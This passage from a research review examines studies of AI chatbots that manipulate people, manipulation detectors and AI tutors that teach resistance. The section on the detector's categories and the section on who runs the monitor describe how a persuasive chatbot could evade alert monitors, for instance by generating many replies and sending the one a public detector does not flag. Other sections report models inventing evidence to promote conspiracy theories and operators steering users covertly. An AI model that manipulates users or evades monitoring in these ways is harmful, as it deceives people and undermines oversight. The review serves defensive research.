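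The conversations with DISARM show something similar. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that its users sent. People argued with the content of the advice in 28% of them, but challenged the chatbot's motives or told it to stop manipulating them in fewer than 5%. Another 40% contained no resistance. That figure overstates how passive people were, because roughly three in eight messages were sent before the first notice. Even so, people with DISARM kept most of their original opinion without resisting much.

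People who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its aim (a correlation of 0.28). But those who already doubted the advice had more reason to argue, so this doesn't show that arguing protects people.

One possible explanation for the gap is that people need a better option to resist a chatbot's influence, but not to notice it. In the hotel choice, people could look up a cheaper and better-rated hotel next to the one the chatbot preferred. People choosing a book had only the chatbot's lukewarm descriptions of the alternatives. A course or an alert might improve recognition without changing what people do, or the reverse, so researchers need to measure both.

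### False alarms

For each person, the detector in *AI Watchdog* missed about 1.3 of the ten scripted tactics and raised about four alerts on the 18 ordinary turns. Each person therefore saw about 13 alerts, nearly a third of them on ordinary turns. Some of those may have been correct, since a chatbot can be manipulative without being instructed to, but the human coders found manipulation in only 2% of ordinary turns.

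The problem would be much worse outside the laboratory, because more than a third of the turns in this experiment were meant to be manipulative. If only 20 of every 1,000 replies were manipulative, a detector with the same error rates would catch 17 of them and raise about 220 false alarms, so 93% of its alerts would be wrong.

The detector's developer could set it to flag fewer replies, but it would then miss more manipulative ones. Its d′, the measure of discernment from signal detection theory, is about 1.9. If the usual assumptions hold, a cut-off high enough to make half of its alerts correct at this rate of manipulation would catch only about a quarter of the manipulative replies.

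False alarms do harm even when people read them carefully. If Nadia asks a chatbot about a medicine and an alert flags sound advice, she may ignore the advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with a wearable fact-checker whose mistakes steered people away from accurate information.

### Getting used to the alerts

People stop paying attention to warnings they see often. Researchers have studied this mostly with computer security warnings, where changing a warning's appearance slows this loss of attention but doesn't prevent it. In a brain-imaging study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe, people were more likely to disregard a warning that interrupted a task than one that appeared at a quieter moment.

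Chatbot alerts are hard to time because they are most relevant when the person is busy reading or deciding. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of DISARM, and most wanted to know about the manipulation without repeated interruptions. They also rarely used a detailed panel that stayed open beside the chat. The final version therefore interrupts people only once, after they have had time to read the reply, and lets them open the rest if they want to.

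This should be easier to live with, but it leaves more to the user. Both experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show whether people would still look at the tags after a month. If people habituate to alerts as they do to security warnings, alerts are most effective in the first session.

Silence can also mislead people, since someone used to the dog barking may take a quiet dog as a sign that the chatbot is being fair. Smith and colleagues raise a related worry, which they call a "protective honeypot". An interface that points out manipulation may reassure people that it is safe to keep talking, when they would be better off closing the chat.

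### Avoiding the detector's categories

A detector finds what its developers designed it to detect. The frightened elderly neighbours in Nadia's conversation would probably count as emotional pressure under DISARM's categories, but they don't fit any of the five categories in *AI Watchdog*. Her chatbot's accurate figures from the first six months would be even harder to catch, because each reply is fair enough on its own. The *AI Watchdog* detector judges one exchange at a time, so it could not detect that every figure came from the same convenient period. Even a detector that read the whole conversation would not have the second-year figures, because the chatbot never mentioned them.

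A chatbot can also influence people without making any claim. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a simulated shopping agent that steered customers with the questions it asked. For example, a camera seller could ask how important battery life is, because the sponsored camera does well on it, and never ask about weight. In 40 test cases, a language model acting as the shopper's agent chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% after questions targeted to favour it. The targeted questions made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none.

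No human shoppers took part, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. But it is hard to see what an alert would highlight in a polite question about battery life. One of the study's measures could miss the one-sided questioning, although judging the whole conversation revealed it. Developers of live alerts would probably do better to assess the conversation as a whole than to keep adding tactics to a list.

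None of these experiments included a chatbot that tried to get past the alerts. In *AI Watchdog*, the tactics came at fixed points whatever the dog did. The DISARM chatbot had to retire a tactic after using it three times, but this rule was meant to keep it unpredictable and applied regardless of which tactics the interface had exposed. A persuader that learned from the alerts could drop whatever set them off, just as it could avoid the tactics covered by a training course.

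### Who runs the monitor

A monitor that can protect people's choices can also steer them. In *AI Watchdog*, alerts changed what people chose without making them more aware of manipulation, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that such a monitor is a second layer of persuasion. If a hotel paid for the monitor, for example, the monitor could issue an alert whenever the chatbot recommended a competitor. The user would have no easy way to tell a biased alert from a mistaken one, especially if a third of the unbiased alerts were wrong.

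The monitor also has to read everything, and in a survey that the researchers cite, 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. A company that collected these conversations could also record who ignores alerts and accepts suggestions. That record would be useful to anyone looking for people who are easy to steer, since people who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to follow the manipulative chatbot (a correlation of 0.22).

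Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend independent audits of the monitor and want it to run on the user's own device. Their prototype sent conversations to the researchers' server, but they chose a detector with public weights so that later versions could run locally. Running it locally would reduce much of the privacy problem, and the public weights would let outsiders inspect the model. They would also help an attacker. The shop owners could download the same detector, have their chatbot draft a dozen replies at every turn, and send Nadia the most persuasive one that doesn't trigger an alert.

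## Using AI systems to teach resistance

A monitor can help Nadia only while it is running, but if an AI system taught her to question a one-sided set of figures, she could use that skill in any conversation.

Researchers have tried using AI systems for three tasks that people often confuse. Before the town's vote, an AI could write an article warning residents about a misleading claim. If Nadia already believed the claim, the AI could talk with her and persuade her that it is wrong. Or it could teach her to judge such claims herself. An article or a conversation succeeds if it changes what she believes about one claim, but teaching succeeds only if she later judges new claims better without the AI.

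### Writing prebunking material

A rumour may spread faster than an expert can write the refutation that claim-based inoculation requires, and AI could solve this problem. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) gave a language model examples of misinformation along with the relevant facts, had experts review its drafts, and revised the model's instructions in response. They could then reuse the instructions for other rumours. They compare their method to an mRNA vaccine platform, which manufacturers can quickly adapt to a new virus.

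*Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes an experiment with 4,293 American voters. Belief in a misleading article's claim rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who read the article without preparation, but fell slightly among those who had first read an AI-written prebunking article. The prebunking articles worked as well without further human review as with it. But experts had already refined the AI's instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI could write effective articles unsupervised.

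The team then compared articles with chatbots in the last two weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 5,432 registered voters to AI-written prebunking or neutral AI-written material, such as advice on planning when to vote. The prebunking covered rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead and impossibly old people on the electoral rolls. GPT-4o delivered the prebunking as an article or in a scripted conversation in which the chatbot used the same facts, asked for the person's reaction and answered questions.

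Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours and rated their agreement with the claims from 0 to 10. After the election, 4,385 of them answered again. The table shows how the prebunked group differed from the control group, with articles and chatbots combined.

| Outcome | Immediately (points) | After the election (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours covered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
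| Belief in the other set of rumours | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (could be chance) |

These effects are small, but the immediate effect on the rumours covered was almost the same for Democrats, independents and Republicans. The gain in confidence may have faded because the election result changed confidence far more than any article could. Republicans became much more confident in the count after their candidate won.

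Linegar and colleagues take the lower belief in the other set of rumours as a sign of broader resistance. That goes further than the evidence, because people read no misleading articles about those rumours, and nobody tested whether their belief would stay low if they did. The chatbot could also draw on general facts about election security, which are relevant to both sets. And because all the rumours were false, people may have become more doubtful of any claim about election fraud, including a true one.

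The researchers had predicted that chatbots would work better than articles. In a simple analysis of the rumours covered, articles lowered belief by 0.66 points and chatbots by 0.29. This difference falls just short of statistical significance, since only 624 people were assigned to articles. The chatbots' result may be weaker partly because 31% of the people assigned to them sent fewer than three messages. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its effect on the rest would be about 0.43 points, which is still less than the effect of articles. Chatbots raised confidence in the national count by 0.20 points and articles by 0.02, but this difference could also be due to chance.

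There is no good evidence, then, that a conversation is worth the extra time and money for delivering a fixed set of facts. An article is cheap and quick to read, and the AI presenters in PERIL's videos have similar advantages. A chatbot may be more useful when each person has a different question. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* reports that the team is working with state officials on chatbots that give voters accurate information about their state's laws and procedures.

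### Correcting a belief in conversation

People who already hold a false belief have their own reasons for it, which a conversation can address one by one. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, talking with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence. AI systems therefore seem to correct false beliefs much as they change political opinions, by supplying facts.

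Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, adapted the instructions from that experiment to test whether such conversations also teach people to judge for themselves. They recruited 105 adults from the United States and the UK for three sessions, two weeks apart. Of these, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Half were real, and AI had generated the others. Participants then discussed each item for up to nine rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items without the chatbot.

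The researchers built the chatbot to persuade. It argued for the correct answer when someone had judged an item wrongly, and reinforced their view when they had judged it correctly.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same items, after the chat compared with before it | +21.3 |
| Items judged before the chat, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 (could be chance) |
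| New items judged alone after the chat, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |

The chatbot was very good at correcting people. They changed their answer in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong one, and kept it in 99% of those they began with a right one.

However, the 21-point gain comes from items that the AI had just discussed with participants, so it mostly measures how readily they accepted the AI's verdict. The researchers had also discarded six of their original 55 items because the AI misjudged them, so agreeing with the AI was always correct in the study, but would not always be in ordinary use.

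### Reliance and loss of skill

People who do well with an AI but fall back to their old level without it are relying on the AI. They have lost skill only if they do worse alone than they did before they used it. Someone who starts at 60% accuracy, reaches 80% with help, and scores 60% alone a month later has neither gained nor lost skill, but if they score 50% alone, something has made them worse.

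The evidence that people learned little is fairly good. Their accuracy at the start of the final session was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, with a 95% confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. Unless the later items were harder, this makes an improvement of more than about two points unlikely.

The evidence that using the AI damaged their skill is much weaker. Accuracy clearly declined only in the test at the end of each session, after people had discussed four items with the chatbot. By the third session, they may have been bored or tired, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness could explain part of the decline. They had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so they could not separate the effect of the chatbot from the effects of repetition or harder items.

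The decline came almost entirely from the fake items. Over the four weeks, accuracy fell by about 26 points on fake items and about 3 points on real ones, and the smaller drop could be chance. If people had only become more likely to answer "real", they should have got more of the real items right. They did not, so the change looks more like a loss of discernment than a response bias. But tired people who stopped looking closely at the pictures could show the same pattern.

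The conversations contain some signs of growing reliance. Expressions of agreement with the AI in people's messages rose from 21% in the first session to 29% in the last. Signs that the chatbot was questioning the person fell from 36% to 25% by the second session. These figures come from counting keywords such as "you're right", so they are a crude measure of what people were thinking.

People's own accounts don't reliably show whether they learned. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as initially sceptical of the AI but later feeling that it had taught them something. One said the AI had taught them to compare several credible sources. Yet accuracy across the whole group did not improve. Another participant noticed the problem, saying that the chatbot had checked the sources for them, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

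A chatbot built to teach might do better than one built to persuade, so these results don't show that AI can't teach discernment.

### Arguing with a chatbot

*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MindFort, a system designed to make people do more of the refuting themselves. Its chatbot, Forty, states a misconception and asks the person to disprove it. In a lesson on dental hygiene, for instance, it suggested that brushing every day harms tooth enamel. When one participant replied that this depended on the toothpaste, Forty asked how they could find out which toothpastes were abrasive, and the participant answered with a point about whitening ingredients. When another participant asked for sources, Forty told them that doing their own search would make them better at countering misinformation.

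The experiment closely follows McGuire's from 1961, with the same 15-point scale and a modern version of one of its topics. The researchers analysed results from 61 people, who each took four lessons on different subjects. Each person argued with Forty in one lesson, read an essay supporting the true belief in another, researched and wrote refutations of four misconceptions in another, and had no preparation in the remaining one. Straight after each preparation, they read a misleading five-paragraph essay that attacked the belief.

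| Preparation | Fall in belief after the attack (points) | Protection compared with no preparation, in a second analysis (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | – |
| Reading | 1.80 | 0.45 (could be chance) |
| Writing | 1.62 | 0.04 (could be chance) |
| Arguing with Forty | 0.50 | 0.32 (could be chance) |

In the first analysis, Forty protected people better than no preparation (p = .001), but its advantages over reading (p = .07) and writing (p = .08) were not significant. In the second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and between topics, no kind of preparation had a significant benefit.

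Outliers may explain some of the disagreement. Szabó and colleagues removed unusually large changes before the first analysis. If most people barely changed their minds after arguing with Forty, this would have excluded the few whose belief collapsed, the people Forty failed to protect. The paper's other averages support this suspicion. Belief rose by 0.24 points during the conversation with Forty but ended 1.35 points below where it began, which implies a fall of about 1.6 points after the attack, rather than 0.5.

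The researchers also report that Forty significantly outperformed both reading and writing once they had adjusted for how far each person's belief fell without preparation. But this adjustment can't change a comparison between two methods that the same person tried. Suppose someone's belief falls by 3 points with no preparation, 2 after reading and 1 after arguing with Forty, so Forty beats reading by 1 point. After the adjustment, reading saved 3 − 2 = 1 point and Forty saved 3 − 1 = 2 points, so the difference is still 1 point. If everyone's differences stay the same, the new result must come from something else, such as which outliers the researchers removed or how they ran the test.

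MindFort is therefore a promising way to practise counterarguing, but the experiment doesn't show that it works better than an essay. The experiment also gives no evidence of a lasting or general skill. The attack came immediately and used the same four misconceptions that people had just studied, whereas in McGuire's experiment refutation failed mainly against new arguments. Every belief under attack was true, so the test can't show whether people who resisted had better judgement or were just stubborn.

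Forty also had to attack the person's belief while helping them defend it, and these roles conflicted. One participant complained that it "seemed to change its position", and another reported losing a little confidence in their belief. Szabó and colleagues suggest using two chatbots, one to attack and one to coach. This would also make it clearer to the learner which arguments to resist.

### Teaching fallacies by asking questions

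LFTutor, by contrast, teaches people to recognise reasoning errors that recur across subjects. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first examined how an ordinary language model tutors. In simulated lessons, GPT-4o tended to repeat what the student had said, and in about half of the conversations it never explicitly challenged them. It usually gave general advice, such as to consider the broader context.

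LFTutor splits an argument into a claim, grounds and a warrant. For example, a student might think a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of the candidate was involved in a scandal. The claim is that the candidate is unfit, and the grounds are the friend's scandal. The warrant is the unstated assumption that a friend's behaviour reflects on the candidate, and this is where the argument fails.

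At each turn, LFTutor first checks whether the student has raised a new point or repeated an old one. It then identifies what the student's reply lacks and chooses one response. If the student is confused, it explains the flaw. If they have given no evidence, it asks for some. If the assumption is missing or weak, it questions that assumption. It offers a refutation only when the argument is complete. Another language model checks that the reply follows the chosen approach before the student sees it.

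The researchers compared LFTutor with GPT-4o in 1,000 simulated lessons each, using a separate model to judge whether the tutor avoided eight common faults. LFTutor avoided them 84.5% of the time on average, compared with 31.2% for GPT-4o with basic instructions and 61.5% for GPT-4o with a list of the faults to avoid. One of the largest improvements was in holding its position, which LFTutor did in 87.9% of lessons, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o with basic instructions.

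If the tutor gives in to a persistent student, the student may conclude that the bad argument was sound. But holding firm helps only if the tutor is right. The researchers chose passages that contained fallacies, so a tutor would not lose marks on this test for wrongly defending its position against a good objection.

Twenty people then debated passages from US presidential debates with both LFTutor and the basic GPT-4o tutor, for five to ten rounds each. They rated LFTutor more helpful for understanding fallacies (4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the basic tutor) and less likely to give in. The participants argued less predictably than the simulated students, sometimes with emotional appeals such as telling the tutor that it didn't care about their opinion.

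Shi and colleagues did not test whether any of these people could find a fallacy in a new passage, either immediately or later. LFTutor follows good teaching practice more closely than an ordinary chatbot does, but there is no evidence yet that people learn more from it. A test of its students, like any test of discernment, should include sound arguments as well as fallacious ones.

### A proposal for courses with an AI co-teacher

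*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes a course that teaches people about AI's failings by letting them experience some under supervision. The course has eight learning outcomes, and the main one is the ability to decide when to accept an AI's answer, check it or ask a human expert. An AI system joins the lessons as a speaking co-teacher, and the human teacher shows students how to disagree with it and correct its mistakes.

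Komissarov expects students to begin by trusting AI too much, become disillusioned when it fails them, and then learn to trust it more selectively. The paper describes a student who asked an AI for feedback on a statistical method and received extensive praise. A classmate immediately spotted a fundamental error. From then on, the student asked the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

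The proposal draws on inoculation theory and treats the AI's mistake as the weakened attack. But a teacher has little control over how harsh a real failure is. Another student in the course had left a program's design to the AI and found it "humiliating" when the program failed during a live demonstration. Flattery and mistakes also differ from deliberate persuasion, so students who learn to catch them may not notice that a chatbot has a hidden aim.

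Komissarov argues that telling students about AI's failings can't replace experiencing them. But the short written warnings Orchinik and Rand tested cut a chatbot's influence by about half within the session. Experience might still produce more lasting protection, but nobody has compared the two directly.

The evidence so far is teaching observations from an online course with 57 students in autumn 2025. The course had no control group and no validated test before and after. Komissarov presents the paper as theory and describes what a proper trial would need. Researchers would randomly assign people to the experience-based course, a course that only explains the problems, or no course, and then, after a delay, measure how they actually use AI, including when it misleads them in ways the course had not covered.

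### Design choices that could favour learning

None of these studies compared a teaching chatbot with a persuading one on a delayed test without AI, so design recommendations are tentative. The best-supported recommendation is to test learners without AI. The AI would have looked impressive if Rani and colleagues had measured accuracy only while people had its help. Ratings of helpfulness would also have been misleading, because some participants felt they had learned even though the group's accuracy did not improve.

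Asking people to answer before the AI does is sensible but doesn't seem to be enough. Rani and colleagues had participants commit to a judgement and state their confidence before every chat, but the participants still learned little. After that first answer, the chatbot found and weighed most of the evidence. A better design might ask learners to find a source or explain a doubt first, as Forty does, and give the answer only after they have tried.

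Some exploratory evidence supports using questions. Rani and colleagues had a language model label the strategies in each conversation. After conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be better at detecting new fake items on their own (a correlation of 0.29). While the AI was helping, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.18), though this could be chance. This pattern would make sense if questions slow people down during the lesson but help them later.

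But the researchers tested many strategies, and one correlation with a p-value of .047 could easily be due to chance. Guiding questions also had a stronger correlation (0.46) with people's accuracy before they talked to the AI, so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. And when the chatbot asked people how confident they were, they tended to do worse alone afterwards (a correlation of −0.42).

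To avoid these problems, a tutor could also reduce its help as the learner improves, so that by the last lesson they do the whole task alone and then receive feedback. It could include exercises in which an AI's answer is wrong, and clearly explain the error afterwards. Participants in the month-long study were right to trust the chatbot because the researchers had removed its errors, but they had no chance to practise deciding when not to trust one.

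LFTutor also suggests giving a tutor a narrow task at each turn and checking its reply. When Shi and colleagues removed the check, the share of lessons in which the tutor properly asked for evidence fell from 96% to 55%. When they let it use several approaches in one reply, it held its position in 61% of lessons instead of 88%. These results show how to keep a tutor on task, not how much people learn from it. The main experiments with all these systems except Komissarov's course used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Newer models may need less supervision.

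### No test yet against a live persuader

None of these studies tested people who had been taught by an AI in a conversation with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Linegar and colleagues and Szabó and colleagues used fixed articles and essays as the attack, and Rani and colleagues used headlines with pictures. The closest evidence comes from LLMimic, a tutorial about AI. Its players did face live chatbots, but they weren't taught by an AI tutor.

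People might do worse against a live persuader than these tests suggest, because a teaching chatbot is unusually cooperative. Forty is meant to be refuted and concedes when it gets a reasonable answer. The shop owners' chatbot would respond to Nadia's best objection with another accurate figure. If she had practised only with Forty, she might think she was wrong because the chatbot didn't concede.

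A useful experiment would compare people taught by an AI tutor with people given the same exercises on paper and people given no training. Some weeks later, everyone would talk with a persuasive chatbot without the tutor's help. The chatbot should run on a different model from the tutor, so that people can't do well just by recognising the tutor's habits.

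## How an AI trainer could become a channel of influence

An AI trainer, a system that teaches people to recognise or resist manipulation, would also be a convenient tool for steering them. Its operator chooses the topic of each lesson and can learn from people's answers which tricks work on them, while learners expect it to tell the truth. Suppose that before the vote, Nadia's town offers residents a free AI course on spotting manipulation, and the shop owners are quietly paying for it.

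The table lists five ways the course could influence her. No published study appears to have tested any of them in an AI trainer, so the observations come from other AI systems.

| Route | In Nadia's course | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the examples | Every manipulative message comes from people who want the street closed to cars | Observed with AI-written history summaries, inferred for lessons |
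| Teaching distrust of rival sources | The local newspaper is the standard example of bias | Observed when the target was a chatbot, inferred for other sources |
| Earning trust that carries over | After several good lessons, she asks the trainer how to vote | Observed between similar questions, inferred for other topics |
| Recording her weaknesses | The operator learns that figures persuade her and fear doesn't | Profiling observed, use of a learner's mistakes inferred |
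| Serving the operator's aims | The shop owners change the trainer's instructions a week before the vote | Observed with general chatbots, inferred for trainers |

### Examples and rival sources

If every example of emotional language comes from one side, Nadia learns to recognize the technique but also gets a false impression of who manipulates people. Each example could be genuine, so checking them one by one would reveal nothing wrong.

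*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies courses. Some read Wikipedia's account and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which were accurate but framed the events differently. Participants then rated their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.67 after summaries with a liberal framing and 3.36 after summaries with a conservative one.

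GPT-4o's default summaries also moved the average to 3.57, although nobody had asked for a slant. A trainer could therefore steer people without its operator intending it. The shift was small (*d* = 0.14) and came from only two events, and Wikipedia may have a slant of its own.

A course can also teach people whom to ignore. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who read the stronger accusation that a chatbot was biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, even though it was correcting real misconceptions. Conversations with an AI may also affect whom people choose to listen to. MIT Sloan reports that people whom an AI had talked out of a conspiracy theory said they were more likely to unfollow those who promote such theories.

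Any honest course has to teach that some sources are unreliable, as the lessons on lateral reading did. A fair course also gives learners evidence they can check elsewhere and holds its sponsor to the same standard. Nadia's course could do neither, even if everything it taught about the newspaper were true.

### Trust and the learner's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's record of being right affects its ability to persuade people later. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of their answers with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

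On the fifth question, it persuaded 95% of students if its earlier answers had all been right, and 61% if they had all been wrong. When its earlier answers had all been right but its fifth was false, it still persuaded 96%, though this group had only 24 students. These rates are unusually high because the fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about.

The chatbot's record mattered only when the researchers showed students the correct answer after each conversation. In experiments without this feedback, people accepted advice from a consistently wrong chatbot 48% of the time and from a consistently right one 38% of the time. An AI trainer usually marks the learner's answers itself, so a dishonest one could make its own record look perfect. All the questions had factual answers, though, and the researchers did not test whether trust earned on physics puzzles would carry over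 to a local vote.

Trust can build quickly. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research in which users trusted flattering chatbots more than other chatbots. But a friendly manner may not be enough to persuade people. In *Personalized to Persuade*, warmth and references to the user's situation each made an assistant less persuasive when used alone.

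A trainer also collects a record of what the learner gets wrong, which is easy to turn into a profile. Akbulut and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to convert questionnaire scores into plain descriptions, such as "likes mental challenges", which a chatbot then used. A chatbot can also adapt to views that people haven't stated. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT fitted its answers to political views it had only inferred.

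Personal information added little to persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. But a learner's record could be more useful to a persuader than facts such as age and party, because it shows which tactics have already worked on that person. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving a persuader such a record.

### An operator's aims

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a much subtler version of this. The study recruited 3,160 people who had used the researchers' chatbot platform for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted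 the conversation.

Hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuader had few opportunities. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations and never raised it with 40% of its users. People who received more of these brief mentions were no more persuaded than those who received fewer.

A trainer wouldn't have to wait for an opportunity to influence someone, because it sets the topic of each lesson. In a smaller test that resembles this situation more closely, Velez and colleagues paid people during the first four weeks to discuss social media with the same chatbot, which gave either a balanced or a favourable account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The effect was modest, but it came from one assigned task.

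Hidden steering has a drawback for the operator, because people with the stealth chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it (differences of 0.12 and 0.11 standard deviations). But someone taking a compulsory course can't leave, and noticing bias may not protect them. In an experiment on defence spending, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that people who already knew more about AI were modestly harder to influence, but recognising the chatbot's bias did not help.

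### One kind of dialogue, two directions

AI systems can talk people out of conspiracy theories, which makes them attractive as trainers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the same kind of conversation could also increase belief in them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot and rated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

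| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
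| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, these chatbots had no consistent advantage when arguing against a theory rather than for it, but arguing against it did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, and 7% did when it argued for it.

The fourth experiment tested GPT-5.2 as well as the last three models in the table. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. A model can therefore resist an operator's instruction to mislead, but the other three mostly followed it.

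People liked the misleading chatbot. In the first experiment, they gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 for the one that argued against the theory. They also thought its arguments were stronger and its manner more collaborative, and rated the two as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both conversations, but more after the misleading one (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). The pattern was similar in the second experiment, although the difference in trust could be due to chance.

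One pooled analysis in the paper reports the opposite ratings, but this conflicts with the individual experiments and the paper's own conclusions, so it may be a labelling error. Costello and colleagues suggest that people preferred the misleading chatbot partly because it supported an idea they already found plausible. Learners could prefer a trainer that confirmed their suspicions for the same reason.

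People who trusted AI more also moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued. This is only a correlation, but it makes a trainer that builds trust in AI look riskier.

Corrections worked well. After the misleading conversation, the researchers told people that the AI had probably deceived them, and a new chatbot rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending lower than it was before the misleading conversation. But the correction came immediately, from a chatbot that had the full transcript and the persuader's instructions. If an AI trainer misled a learner, somebody would have to discover it before anyone could correct the learner's beliefs.

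That may be difficult, because people's public statements changed much less than their beliefs. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. When the chatbot argued against a theory, the share willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the chatbot argued for it, the share rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and each rise could be due to chance. This is reassuring about the spread of conspiracy theories, but outsiders might see little sign that private beliefs had changed.

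### Why accuracy is not enough

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but barely affected its ability to correct them. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. Costello and colleagues treat this experiment as exploratory and recruited its participants separately from those who talked with the standard model.

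The remaining effect came mostly from true claims. A chatbot can truthfully say that governments have run secret experiments, that officials have lied about them and that some files are still closed. Together, these facts make the theory under discussion seem more likely without showing that it is true. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments.

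A model can influence people without leaving out any facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 versions of language models three facts for and three against each of 160 decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model wrote a neutral summary, then one for an institution that wanted people to say yes. The instructions did not ask it to mislead anyone.

When given the institution's aim, the models hardly changed which facts they included. But all 12 tended to put favourable facts earlier and describe them more kindly, as when a cost of up to $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". A fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Giannouris and colleagues did not test the summaries on readers, and the small shifts Shu and colleagues found suggest one such summary would have a limited effect.

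An accuracy rule is still worth having, because it would stop Nadia's course from inventing a survey. But the course could follow that rule and spend a whole lesson on the closure campaign's misleading figures and only one sentence on the shop owners'.

### What a change in belief leaves out

Most trials of AI dialogues measure how much a participant's rating changes between the start and end of a conversation. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that this measure is too narrow. They draw on transcripts from the best-known of these trials, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024).

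Their criticism matters for trainers because the same change in belief can come from weighing evidence or from deferring to a machine that seems to know everything, and a rating can't show which happened. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to record whether people verify claims, defer to the AI or evaluate its arguments critically.

Some people also resist, which the averages don't show. In the transcripts, one participant wrote "I can't argue with a computer", and others dismissed all chatbots as the work of liberals. Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations could harden people's beliefs or discourage them from having more useful conversations later.

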